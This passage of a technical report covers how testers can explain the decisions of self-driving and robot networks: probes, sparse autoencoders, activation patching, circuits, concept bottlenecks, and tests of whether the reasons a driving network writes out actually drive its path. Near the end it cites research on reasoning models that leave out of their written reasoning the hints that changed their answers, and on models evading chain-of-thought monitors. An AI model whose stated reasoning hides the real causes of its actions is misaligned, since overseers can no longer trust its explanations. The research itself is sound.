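Experiments on inputs can test only the factors that a tester has thought of. A tester who has the network's weights can also record its activations and search them for factors the experiments missed. The field that does this, mechanistic interpretability, tries to explain a network's behavior by its internal computations. Researchers developed most of the field's methods on language models, the networks behind chatbots, and have applied them to driving networks and robots mainly since 2025.

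For one input, the activations at one layer form a vector h, which has 384 entries in one of the driving networks described below and 4,096 in one of the robot networks. Obtaining a decision model from these numbers requires identifying and naming a few factors that drive the decision.

### Probes

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to read some quantity y from the activations. The usual kind is linear:

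ŷ = w · h + b

The researcher collects recordings for which y, such as the distance to the car in front, is known, and fits w and b while keeping the network's weights fixed. If the probe is accurate on new recordings, the layer contains information about y in an easily readable form.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, used probes to test whether driving networks anticipate the movements of other vehicles. They divided the area around the car into an 8 × 8 grid and trained probes on the networks' activations to predict which square a nearby vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw inputs, because much of a vehicle's future movement can be predicted from its recent movement. The probes on activations predicted better than those on inputs, but mostly for simple behaviour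 such as driving straight on. In simulated near-collisions, the networks often failed to predict the dangerous vehicle's movement in time. Driving scores had not revealed this weakness, and one of the networks covered 99% of the distance to its goals.

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied six robot policies, five of them vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In all five, a probe on the late layers identified the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy. But one VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, relied heavily on the instruction only when the scene left the goal open. In those scenes, a blank instruction cut its success rate from 98% to 12%. When the scene made the task obvious, it succeeded in 96% of runs with a blank instruction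 and 100% with the right one. Another VLA, π0.5, carried out the task in 29 of 30 runs when told not to.

Confounded factors can also mislead a probe. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for "the road ends here" on recordings from kerbed roads, but the network represents only the rise in the ground. The probe will score perfectly on those roads, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the network detects where the road ends.

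To test whether a network uses the information a probe finds, a researcher can push the activations along the probe's direction w and see whether the output changes. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) applies this check to models that describe traffic scenes. Jeon and colleagues similarly replaced a network's mistaken prediction about another vehicle with the correct one, and the car's internal plan moved towards a safer path. However, they read that plan from the activations with a second probe, so the car might still have driven as before.

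### Sparse dictionaries

A probe finds only what the researcher chose to look for. Researchers can also examine units one by one to find candidate variables they didn't specify in advance, but a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. The common explanation is that a network represents more features than it has units, where a feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for something recognisable. Each feature is spread over many units that it shares with other features.

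A sparse dictionary tries to separate these patterns. It approximates the activations as a sum of a few entries from a long list:

h ≈ Dz = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each column dᵢ of D is the pattern for one feature, and zᵢ is the strength of that feature for this input. Nearly all the z's must be zero. A sparse autoencoder learns both parts. Its encoder computes z = max(0, Wh + c), and training adjusts W, c and D to minimise

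‖h − Dz‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

averaged over many recorded activations. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many features, with λ setting the balance. Many recent versions drop the second term and simply keep the k largest values.

The features found this way have no names, so researchers usually name each one by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, trained a dictionary of 256 features on GTRS, a driving network that scores a fixed set of candidate paths and picks the best. One feature was most active at yellow road markings on left turns. Several responded to a vehicle ahead and differed in how sensitive they were to its distance, type and colour. Such names are guesses, because the images that activate a feature most usually have more than one thing in common.

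*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes several ways dictionaries go wrong. In a poorly tuned dictionary, 10% to 50% of the features rarely or never become active. Features also split as the dictionary grows. For example, one feature for the word "bank" becomes separate features for investment banks and river banks. The number of causes a tester finds therefore depends partly on the chosen dictionary size.

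Absorption, a more serious fault for safety work, occurs when a general feature does not activate on some inputs because a more specific feature activates instead. In the survey's example, a feature for words that start with S does not activate on "short", which has its own feature. By analogy, a feature that a tester has labelled "pedestrian" might not activate for pedestrians with umbrellas, even though the network detects them.

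The features also depend on the random seed used in training. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of them reappear when someone repeats the training with a different seed. Common, clear features tend to reappear but rare ones vary, which is a problem for testers because they care a great deal about rare situations.

Researchers usually judge how much a dictionary misses by the share of the activations' variance it reproduces, but this can be a poor guide to behaviour. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced robot policies' activations with their reconstructions while the policies performed tasks in simulation. For the policy OpenVLA, the reconstructions captured between 91% and 99.9% of the variance, depending on the layer, yet the success rate fell from 68% to nearly zero at three of the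 four layers tested and to 35% at the other. Another policy, π0.5, still succeeded in at least 95% of runs at every layer tested.

Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to how the policies issue commands. OpenVLA chooses each component of a movement from 256 fixed values, so a small error can make it choose the wrong one, and the errors build up. In the failed runs, the arm typically almost stopped. The camera image then stopped changing, so nothing prompted the policy to move again. π0.5 produces smooth sequences of movements, which tolerate small errors better.

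A researcher can avoid this damage when testing a single feature by adding only the intended change:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

where z′ is the feature list after the edit. The part of h that the dictionary failed to capture then stays in place.

### Activation patching

Patching shows which internal values make a difference to the output. For the car and the cliff it would go as follows:

1. Run the network on a recording of a kerb at the road's edge and save all the activations. The car turns away. This is the clean run.
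2. Run it on the same recording with the rise edited out, and save those activations too. If the car responds to the rise, it drives on. This is the corrupt run.
3. Run the kerb recording again, but overwrite one internal value with its counterpart from the corrupt run. Let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from that of the clean run, then repeat with the next value.

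If f is the output, the effect of value i is

f(clean) − f(clean, with hᵢ taken from the corrupt run)

A large effect means that this value is necessary for the clean output. Researchers also patch in the opposite direction, restoring one clean value in the corrupt run to test whether that value is enough to bring the behaviour back. The result is a map of the places that carry the difference between the two inputs. The map omits anything the inputs share, such as the painted line in both recordings, even if the network depends on it.

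Some researchers use zero or an average as the replacement instead of a value from a second input. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this can change which components seem important.

Patching one value at a time also misses values that back each other up. Grant and colleagues switched off single dictionary features in robot policies and found no effect for 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations, depending on the policy. They think this is because several features carry the same information.

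Patching every value separately takes one run for each. A cheaper approximation uses the gradient:

effect of value i ≈ (∂f/∂hᵢ) × (hᵢ clean − hᵢ corrupt)

One backward pass through the network gives this estimate for all values. The estimate is reliable when the output responds nearly in proportion to the change, but can be very inaccurate otherwise. Motzkus and Bernhard therefore use it to shortlist features, which they then patch exactly. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) combines the same two techniques to locate where π0.5 and another VLA, GR00T N1.7, process changes in the wording of an instruction.

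### Circuits

Patching identifies important places in a network, and a circuit adds the connections between them. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections claimed to produce a given behaviour. Researchers found the early circuits by hand. ACDC, an algorithm from 2023, automates the search. It starts with all the connections, tests each one by patching, and removes those that hardly affect the output. Faster methods use gradients to rank the connections and keep the highest-ranked ones.

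The algorithm returns a diagram of how the parts are connected, and somebody still has to work out what each part does. When the nodes are dictionary features, they already have provisional names. Motzkus and Bernhard built such a diagram for GTRS, which has separate outputs for collision risk, progress, compliance with traffic lights and so on. The features for a vehicle ahead influenced all of these outputs, including the one for traffic lights, probably because a vehicle close in front often means a queue at a junction, so close vehicles and traffic lights appeared together in the training data.

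This is useful to testers because it suggests a specific experiment, in which the car approaches a red light with nobody in front of it. Motzkus and Bernhard showed that the feature affects the traffic-light score, but they did not show whether it ever makes GTRS choose a path through a red light.

A circuit's measured accuracy depends on which connections researchers keep when they test it. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for continuing a repeated sequence from five small language models. Most studies score a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of the chosen components. When they kept only the connections that the search algorithm had selected, accuracy was up to 85 percentage points lower. Repeated searches also returned different circuits for what appeared to be the same computation.

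### Replacement models and attribution graphs

A dictionary describes the activations at one layer but not how the network computed them. Researchers describe the computation by rebuilding part of the network out of features. Most of the networks in this section are transformers, which treat an input as a row of positions, each holding, for example, a word fragment or a patch of an image. Attention layers move information between positions, and blocks of ordinary units process it at each position. A transcoder learns to predict a block's output from the block's input using a few active features. In a replacement model, transcoders replace all the blocks.

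A researcher can use this model to draw an attribution graph for a single input. Its nodes are the active features, and each arrow shows how much one feature contributed to another or to the output. To make the contributions add up, the researcher freezes the attention layers and some scaling factors as they were in the original run, and adds a correction for the transcoders' errors. The replacement then matches the original exactly on that input, but this is not evidence that the features explain the computation, because the corrections guarantee the match.

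The replacement matches the network much less closely without the corrections. Barez and colleagues cite a test on an 18-layer language model in which the replacement gave the same most likely next word fragment as the original for only about half of the prompts. That is far better than chance, since a language model chooses among many thousands of fragments, but far too low for the replacement to stand in for the network in a safety test. They caution that the model was small and that fidelity varies with the task, and they recommend measuring fidelity for each network.

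### Driving networks

Researchers have so far studied driving networks mainly with probes, dictionaries and patching. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, used a procedure close to the one a tester would follow. The network they studied plans the next five seconds from one front camera, the car's recent motion and a route command (left, right or straight on). They changed only the image, turning green lights red or adding stop signs and pedestrians. In one example, the planned path changed from driving on to a full stop.

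They then checked whether dictionary features carried these effects. If a feature becomes more active when the light turns red and passes that information to the planner, increasing it by hand should make the car brake. The effect was in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one explains about 3% of the variance in the other. The image edits are good evidence that the network responds to red lights, but there is only weak evidence that it does so through these features.

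The same study combined 9,000 images with different route commands and recent motions to measure what the features depend on. About 67% of the variation in the features came from the command and the motion alone, and the remaining 33% involved the image. This fits the earlier finding that a planner can do well on recorded drives while hardly using its cameras. But the percentages depend on which combinations the researchers chose, some of which would never occur on a road. The study also reports that groups of features reveal the route command with 98.3% accuracy, but this is less impressive given that the network receives the command as an input.

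Motzkus and Bernhard changed how the GTRS network drives by switching off three of its features. They tested it on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. Inserting the dictionary lowered the network's overall score from 0.524 to 0.496, and switching off the three features then raised it to 0.593. The altered network stayed on the drivable area more reliably (0.875 against 0.746) but made less progress (0.538 against 0.638), so it had become more cautious. They had chosen the features for their influence on the scores, so the result does not show what the features represent. Switching off three random features would show how much of the gain depends on which features are chosen.

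Their most useful result for a tester may be the much simpler finding that removing the rear camera from iPad, another driving network, left its feature activations unchanged. A decision model of iPad can therefore leave out everything behind the car, and a tester can predict problems wherever a safe decision depends on a vehicle approaching from behind.

These two studies scored planned paths without letting the network drive. *VLADriveBench* (2026) reports an intervention made while a network, Alpamayo v1.5, was driving in the simulator CARLA. Alpamayo writes out its reasoning before it plans a path, and the researchers inserted a mention of a car into this text on an empty road. After 5.9 seconds the vehicle had travelled 20.1 metres less than normal, about a third of the route. Reinserting the network's own text had no clear effect, so the insertion process did not cause the slowdown.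 The written reasoning is one cause of what this network does, though other causes may never appear in the text. The effects were three to five times weaker in an older version, Alpamayo R1.

### Robot policies

Robot arms are slower than cars and do less damage, so researchers can intervene on the real machine. In an early study, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) fixed selected activations to change aspects of an arm's movement, such as its speed. They tested the method on OpenVLA in simulation and on a physical UR5 arm controlled by π0, a predecessor of π0.5.

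When a trained robot arm picks up a cup, it may be locating the cup, or it may be moving to the place where the cup stood during training. The cup was nearly always in the same place, so the two explanations are confounded. To try to separate them, Grant and colleagues recorded a policy's activations during one task and wrote them into the same policy during another. In simulation, π0.5 followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The figure was 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5, so the effect depends heavily on how a policy is built.

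They repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a physical UR10e arm. The arm carried out the recorded task instead of the instructed one in 26 of 26 runs for one pair of tasks, and in 18 of 26 with the tasks swapped. Random changes of the same size had this effect in 0 of 25 and 1 of 23 runs. They then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position during the recording. With the recorded activations in place, the arm went to the old position in all 50 runs.

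Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy stores movements tied to fixed coordinates, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. They used recorded activations to overwrite the last two of the 18 layers that generate movements in π0.5. Activations that late in the computation are probably close to the finished commands, and replaying finished commands would send any arm to the old position, even one that finds objects by sight. Without the recorded activations, the same arm went to the object in its new place. Behavioural tests are better evidence that training positions matter. In a benchmark that Grant and colleagues cite, π0.5 succeeded in at most 38% of runs after small shifts in the objects' positions.

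Jin and colleagues looked for features linked to particular moments in a movement, such as the gripper closing. Switching off individual features of this kind lowered OpenVLA's success rate in simulation. In π0.5, editing single features in the part that processes images and language had almost no effect, while editing nearly any selection of highly ranked features in the part that generates movements made the policy fail. Neither result is much evidence of what a feature does. In trials on a real robot, single edits changed the motion in ways that the success rate did not capture. The team acknowledges that the interventions could not cleanly isolate causes.

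Some purposes don't require knowing the cause of a failure. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) looks for features associated with success or failure in 500 robot runs. A reliable association could warn an operator in time, even if nobody knew why the robot was about to fail.

### What does not carry over from language models

The figures above for circuits and replacement models come from language models, as do most of the known faults of dictionaries. Machines that move are harder to analyse for several reasons.

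Features are harder to name in a robot's network than in a language model, where a researcher can often read off which words a feature makes more likely. Jin and colleagues point out that this method fails for robots because a shift in the gripper's position has no entry in a vocabulary. Continuous outputs also make it harder to decide what counts as an effect. If a patch changes the steering by half a degree, the change may be noise, or it may put the car in the next lane a few seconds later.

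This problem is worse in a closed-loop test, where the machine's actions affect what its sensors receive next, as they do on the road. In an open-loop test, the network responds to recordings that stay the same whatever it does. Patching measures the effect at one step, but later steps may correct the change or amplify it, as in OpenVLA's stalled arm. Finding out requires letting the machine run, which is slow in simulation and slower on hardware. Gagvani and colleagues list the lack of a closed-loop test as a limitation of their work.

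There is little evidence on networks that combine several kinds of sensor. Gagvani and colleagues used a single camera and did not study multiple cameras or laser scanners. Attribution graphs seem poorly suited to these networks because many of the networks combine their inputs through attention, and the graphs hold attention fixed. A graph might show that the camera outweighed the laser scanner at one moment, but not what would have reversed that.

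Safe driving also depends on what is absent from the scene. Motzkus and Bernhard found that GTRS gives its highest score for traffic-light compliance when there is no traffic light, because this output actually predicts that no violation will occur. Methods that trace active features are weak at explaining decisions based on detecting nothing, including a decision to drive on because the car missed a pedestrian.

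### What each method gives a tester

A tester needs a model that identifies the causes of a decision by name, predicts what the system will do in new situations and accounts for the whole decision. Obtaining the model must not require more labour or access than the programme can provide.

| Method | Named causes | New situations | Coverage | Labour and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | Only those the tester asks about, with no proof of use | Unreliable if factors were confounded in the recordings | One quantity at a time | Labelled recordings and read access; cheap |
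| Sparse dictionaries | Many candidates, with names that need checking | Weak for rare features | Most of the variance at one layer, sometimes little of the behaviour | Many recordings, training, and long work on names |
| Activation patching | Places that matter; names must come from elsewhere | Good only for contrasts like the one tested | The difference between two inputs | Access to change activations; one run per value |
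| Circuit discovery | A wiring diagram, named only if its nodes are features | Uncertain; depends on the inputs used in the search | One behaviour, often less than the score suggests | Many patching runs, then interpretation |
| Attribution graphs | Chains of provisionally named features | One input per graph | Most steps for that input, but not attention | A trained replacement for much of the network; the most expensive |

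None of these methods yields a finished decision model, and hardly any of the studies used an internal finding to predict behaviour in a new situation and then checked the prediction. At present the methods are most useful for suggesting what to test. Probes and dictionaries can add factors to the tester's list that no expert would have named, such as the car ahead that affects a traffic-light score. Testers can then vary the inputs to see whether those factors change what the machine does. With this check, a spurious dictionary feature only wastes an experiment, but a cause that the dictionary misses remains a risk.

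Access may be a greater obstacle than the amount of work. All five methods require reading the network's activations, and most also require changing them, but the military programmes that Porter and colleagues dealt with would not even let testers attach instruments. A developer could run the analysis and hand over the results, but the tester would then have to trust the developer's choice of recordings, dictionary size and feature names. The analysis can also take a lot of work. Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 dictionaries and ran over 420,000 episodes to study six policies. A team testing one system would need far fewer, but it would have to repeat much of the work whenever the developer retrained the network, because the old features might no longer be there.

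## Systems built to expose their reasons

Analysing a finished network is laborious partly because its developers did not design it to be readable. Developers can instead choose a design that exposes some or all of the decision model. Porter and colleagues place designs on two scales, from symbolic to sub-symbolic and from modular to monolithic.

### Symbolic and modular designs

A system is symbolic to the extent that the quantities it processes mean something to a person. The rule "if the road ends within 10 metres, turn away" is symbolic, while a network's activations are sub-symbolic. A system is modular to the extent that it consists of parts that pass their outputs to one another. In a monolithic system, all inputs enter together and all outputs leave together, with no readable stage in between. Most systems lie between these extremes. The two properties tend to go together, since large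 neural networks are usually both sub-symbolic and monolithic.

A tester can read a symbolic system's design to find out which information changes its decisions. In a modular system, the tester can see where each piece of information goes and how it is transformed along the way. A tester can do neither with a monolithic neural network. A symbolic system's behaviour can still be hard to predict, because a few thousand simple rules can interact in ways that nobody can work out in their head.

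Suppose the developers of the car at the cliff had split its software into a perception network, which estimates the distance to the road's end, and a handwritten rule that turns the car away at 10 metres. A tester can see from this design that the decision to turn depends only on the estimated distance, but not how the network arrives at that estimate. If the network learned on kerbed roads, it may be using the rise in the ground to locate the road's end, in which case the car will still drive off the cliff. The modular design still narrows the problem to one part, which the tester can examine using still pictures, without driving the car.

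Making a system readable can reduce its performance. According to Porter and colleagues, fully symbolic systems are hard to optimise and typically do worse than sub-symbolic ones on the specialised tasks that developers build systems for today. Handwritten rules also fail in situations they don't cover, and experts cannot simply supply the missing rules because people are unaware of much of what goes into their own decisions. Developers therefore often build hybrids whose modules use neural networks internally but exchange readable quantities.

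### Cascading compositional verification

For hybrids, Porter and colleagues propose a procedure called cascading compositional verification. Their example is an imaginary vision system that recognises manufactured objects from any angle. It has a chain of five modules, and a separate module estimates how far away the object is:

1. The first takes the colour values of the pixels and finds the endpoints of continuous edges.
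2. The second joins edges into corners.
3. The third builds shapes from the corners.
4. The fourth decides which shapes belong to the same object.
5. The fifth recognises the object from the arrangement of its shapes.

Testing begins with individual modules. The third module takes a list of corners as input, so the tester can generate lists covering the full range of possible inputs without taking any photographs, and can work out which shapes the module should return. This removes much of the difficulty of finding realistic test data.

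The tester then joins the modules into longer and longer chains, starting from each end. Working forwards, the tester runs modules 1 and 2 together, then 1 to 3, and so on, which shows how well each module handles the real output of the ones before it. Working backwards, the tester runs module 5 alone, then 4 and 5, then 3 to 5, which shows how much a mistake at a given stage affects the final answer. If a chain starts failing when a module is added, the fault is probably in that module or its connection to its neighbour.

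Errors carry forward along the chain. Let rᵢ be the probability that the output of module i is correct. If the module is right with probability pᵢ when its input is correct and with probability qᵢ when its input is wrong, then

rᵢ = pᵢ rᵢ₋₁ + qᵢ (1 − rᵢ₋₁)

with r₀ = 1. Take invented figures in which every module is right 98% of the time on correct input. If no module can recover from a wrong input (q = 0), the whole chain is right 0.98⁵, or about 90%, of the time. If each module recovers half the time, the figure is about 96%. Statistical uncertainty accumulates too. With 200 test inputs per module, each estimate of 98% has a standard error of about one percentage point, and the 90% for the chain has one of about two. Porter and colleagues mention an IDA method for carrying uncertainty across separately tested modules, but say that the problem is not fully solved.

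Standard compositional verification tests only the individual modules, on the assumption that a system of working parts will work. Porter and colleagues reject this for autonomous systems, whose behaviour may emerge only when the parts interact, may involve feedback and may vary from run to run. In the vision example, module 1 might miss edges in shadow. A tester who gave module 2 only complete outlines would have measured p₂ accurately but would not have learned how the module handles outlines with gaps. The formula would also mislead because it treats all wrong inputs alike, whereas a gap in shadow may be far harder to recover from than a slightly misplaced edge. Feedback could compound the error. If module 5's first guess helped module 1 decide where to look for missing edges, a wrong guess could lead module 1 to find edges that appear to confirm it.

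The readable labels passed between modules, which a monolithic network lacks, are also useful in live trials. These trials can rarely use real enemy aircraft or put people in danger. Instead, a tester can change a label as it passes from perception to planning, so that a friendly F-35 is labeled a hostile jet or a mannequin is labeled a living person, and then observe the system's decision.

### Concept bottlenecks and readable policies

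A concept bottleneck applies the same idea inside a single trained network. The network first computes a short list of named quantities and then bases its output on that list alone:

c = g(x), y = f(c)

Here x is the image, c the list of concepts and y the output. Developers need training images labeled for every concept. They can train g and f separately, or jointly with one score for the accuracy of both concepts and outputs. To test whether a concept affects the output, a tester can overwrite its value and see whether the output changes.

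In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) measured how bottlenecks affect accuracy on two tasks. In identifying 200 species of bird, an ordinary network was wrong on 17.5% of the images. Bottlenecks using 112 concepts, such as wing colour, were wrong on 19.9% when trained jointly and about 24% when trained in separate stages. In grading arthritis from knee X-rays, the bottlenecks did slightly better than the ordinary network, with a typical error of about 0.42 grades against 0.44. The effect on accuracy therefore seems to depend on how well the listed concepts cover the task. Doctors already grade knees by a short list of signs, but no such list exists for everything that matters in driving.

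Concepts can also leak, because the values in c are usually probabilities and the exact number can carry information unrelated to the concept's name. Suppose a car's bottleneck outputs 0.97 for "road ends" at a kerb and 0.91 at a cliff, and the second stage turns the car away only above 0.95. A tester would read both values as "yes, the road ends" and wrongly conclude that the car will turn away both times.

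Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They gave a bottleneck only two concepts, "this is a 4" and "this is a 5", and had it decide whether other digits were odd or even. The correct answer for both concepts was always "no", which doesn't help with this task, yet the network did better than chance by using the concepts' exact probabilities. Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 prevents most of this leakage but lowers accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. Rounding also doesn't correct a concept that g computes from the wrong cue, such as a road's end inferred from a kerb.

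Another approach restricts the policy itself to a readable form, such as a short program or a small decision tree. This policy controls the machine directly, so there is no gap between model and system, as there can be with a tree extracted from a network after training. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for short programs to drive a simulated racing car, using a trained neural network to guide the search. The programs had slower lap times than the network but drove more smoothly, and they could finish on unfamiliar tracks where the network crashed. However, the programs received named quantities as inputs, such as the car's speed and its position on the track. A car with cameras would still need a network to produce those quantities, and the tester would again have to find out how that network computes them.

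### Reasons written in words

Many recent driving networks are monolithic but write out a reason before they act. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes one. A vision-language network receives images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and optional instructions, and writes a short explanation. A second network then produces a path for about the next six seconds.

NVIDIA trained the system on what it calls chain-of-causation data, designed to correct faults in earlier collections of driving explanations. Some of those explanations were vague ("be cautious"), some gave superficial causes such as sunny weather, and some referred to events after the decision, because the labellers had watched the whole clip. For the new data, labellers first find the moment when the driver decided. They then note the factors relevant to the decision, using only what was visible before that moment. Next,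 they choose at most one decision about speed and one about steering from a closed list of 15, which includes yielding, following the vehicle ahead and changing lane. The last step combines the decision and the factors into a short written explanation. People do part of this work, and an automatic pipeline does the rest.

These rules make the explanations far more useful to a tester, because "yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" implies a prediction about what would happen without the pedestrian. But the labels record someone's view of why a driver acted, and training a network to write similar sentences doesn't guarantee that they describe the network's own computation.

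In NVIDIA's own tests, planning was up to 12% more accurate on difficult cases than with a version that produced only paths, and the rate of leaving the road in simulation was 35% lower. Further training that rewarded agreement between explanations and actions raised that agreement by 37%. These results don't show that the explanations cause the actions. Learning to write explanations might improve how a network interprets road scenes even if the path never depended on the text, and an explanation and a path can agree because both depend on the same images.

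The wiring of the system permits either explanation. As *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes it, the part of Alpamayo that produces the path has access to the network's stored values for the images, the car's motion and the prompt as well as for the written reason. As a structural causal model, with X for everything the system receives, C for the written reason and A for the path:

C := f(X)

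A := g(X, C)

The path may depend heavily on C, or g may not use C at all. In ordinary driving, X determines both the reason C and the path, so they vary together, as the kerb and the road's edge did. To tell which possibility is true, a researcher has to change C while holding X fixed.

### Tests of whether the written reason drives the action

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye*, trained several versions of the same vision-language network on about 50,000 driving scenes. Some versions learned to write a reason before the plan, and some lacked the cameras or the "priors", a text giving the car's speed, recent path and route. The closed-loop scores below are for three-second plans, and higher is better.

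| What the network had | Score |
|---|---|
| Cameras, priors and written reasoning | 92.38 |
| Cameras and priors, no reasoning | 92.60 |
| Priors only | 92.54 |
| Cameras and reasoning, no priors | 79.19 |

Neither writing a reason nor receiving visual input of the road measurably changed the score. In the first version, Song and colleagues also replaced the decision in the written reason with an incompatible one from another scene, and the score fell only slightly, from 92.38 to 92.17. They conclude that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not cause the plan.

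Their results reflect the benchmark as much as the reasoning. As on nuScenes, a network can score well without images of the road, so the test cannot show much about whether putting observations into words helps. Part of the drop without priors is also unsurprising, because the network needs a route to determine where to turn. Song and colleagues also cite attention as evidence. In the last layer, 27% of the plan's attention went to the priors, 19% to the reasoning and 2% to the images. A 19% share hardly suggests that the network ignores the text, but attention is a poor measure of cause.

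A more telling test mirrored the car's recorded path, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, without changing the images. In every inspected case, the network wrote a correct argument for, say, a left turn and then planned a right turn. A reason doesn't have to cause an action to be useful. If the words and the path both responded to the same pedestrian, the words would still name the right cause, and a tester could use them as a decision model. In this test, however, the path followed a different cause from the one the words named.

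Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four existing driving networks, including Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, Alpamayo-1.5. They fed each network an altered version of its own reasoning about a scene and measured how far the path moved. They deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler, negated the decision, had a language model rewrite it, or swapped in a decision from another scene. A network may react to any change of wording, so for the edits that changed the meaning they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

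effect = D(path after the edit, original path) − D(path after a paraphrase, original path)

where D is a distance between two paths. In all four networks, changing the meaning moved the path only a little compared with blanking the cameras.

Manalu and colleagues also used software to erase from the images the object that a network's reasoning had named, along with its shadow and reflections. They then had the network write a new reason and plan a new path. This is close to what a certification tester would want to do, since it treats the written reason as a hypothesis and tests it by changing the scene. They conclude from both kinds of test that the reasoning is only weakly coupled to the driving.

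*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports an even stronger result. Inserting reasons for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration into the same scene produced nearly identical paths, as long as the network had either its cameras or its record of recent motion. The inserted text had no measurable effect on Alpamayo-1.5 under any conditions, and it had a small effect on another network, OpenREAD, once the cameras were off.

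This seems to contradict the closed-loop experiment in *VLADriveBench*, where mentioning a non-existent car in Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning slowed the vehicle considerably. The studies may disagree because they measured effects differently. A slight reduction in speed looks negligible in one planned path but adds up when the vehicle executes plan after plan. The kind of text may also matter, since a report of a car ahead gives the planner a reason to slow down, while an order to turn may conflict with its other inputs. Until somebody runs the same edits in both settings, finding no measurable effect on single plans is weak grounds for ignoring the text in a moving car.

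Resistance to false text can also make a system safer. A car that accelerated towards a visible pedestrian because its text described the road as clear would be more dangerous than one that followed its cameras. Replacing the text with a false reason tests whether the text can override the other inputs, but an explanation can be useful without doing so. Deleting the text is a fairer test of whether the network normally relies on it.

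Training may strengthen the link between reason and plan, which could explain why *VLADriveBench* found weaker effects in Alpamayo-R1 than in Alpamayo-1.5. According to Manalu and colleagues, the two share an architecture, but the R1 they tested had only learned from examples, while 1.5 also had a stage of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). NVIDIA's paper describes a reinforcement learning stage for R1 too, so tests of the version without it don't show how well NVIDIA's full training process works. Song and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on their own networks and found no improvement, though they rewarded accurate plans and correct format, not agreement between reason and plan.

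General reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, show a similar weakness. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Such omissions are serious for a tester, because a model of a system's decisions that leaves out a cause will fail wherever that cause changes.

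More encouragingly, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that written reasoning is much more revealing when a model cannot solve the task without it. If that carries over to driving, it would explain the weak coupling between written reasons and driving plans, because a network that can plan the next few seconds from its speed and cameras does not need the text. Written reasons might then be most trustworthy in rare, complicated scenes, where testers most need them and standard benchmarks are least useful.

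### Built-in recording and cognitive instrumentation

A system can also expose its decisions by recording the values it uses, without explaining them. Porter and colleagues want every autonomous system to have built-in infrastructure that records at least its inputs and actions, and preferably its intermediate results. Human observers cannot supply this data because they would record two situations that differ in thousands of input values as the same "pedestrian crossing, light rain", and a deterministic system would then seem to behave at random.

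The Department of Defense uses the term "cognitive instrumentation" for recording a system's internal state and decisions in its September 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems. Developers build tools into the system that capture data during testing and in service, including sensor readings, the system's internal representation of its surroundings, and how it reached a decision. Testers display the data, look for points of high uncertainty or possible bias, and vary the test conditions to see how the recorded values change.

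The main benefit of instrumentation is diagnosis. According to the guidebook, it can help distinguish between coding errors, inadequate algorithms, insufficient training data and faulty sensors or hardware. In Tate's example, a vehicle hits a tree. If the log contains no object at that position, the fault lies in detection. If it contains an object labelled as tall grass, the fault lies in recognition, and if it contains a tree and a path straight through it, the fault lies in planning. But a log does not always show why a part failed. The "tall grass" label might result from too few trees in the training data or from a poor algorithm, and it would take further experiments to determine which.

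Recording also lets testers gather evidence about actions a system is not yet allowed to take. Porter and colleagues describe an aircraft approved only for reconnaissance, which flies real missions and records what it would have done if it had been allowed to make electronic attacks. Testers can review those decisions before anyone extends its permission. The record is open-loop, because the aircraft never carries out those decisions.

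An enemy who could read the logs might reconstruct how the system works, and one who could alter them might corrupt later training or testing. The guidebook warns of added complexity, high development costs and more data than testers can handle, and says that resources for cognitive instrumentation are currently lacking.

It also acknowledges that instrumentation may not be enough to make a system understandable, "especially for AI components", so testers may still need explainable-AI tools or other evaluations. On the next page, it claims that instrumentation mitigates the black-box problem by making the internal workings of AI algorithms visible. The two statements are consistent only if those workings can be visible without being intelligible. In a hybrid design, the connections between modules carry named quantities, which are the obvious things to record. Porter and colleagues point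 out that in a monolithic network it is unclear what to record beyond the first inputs and the final outputs. Testers could use a log of the network's activations to build probes and dictionaries, but they would still have to work out what the activations mean.

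## Verifying the model against the network

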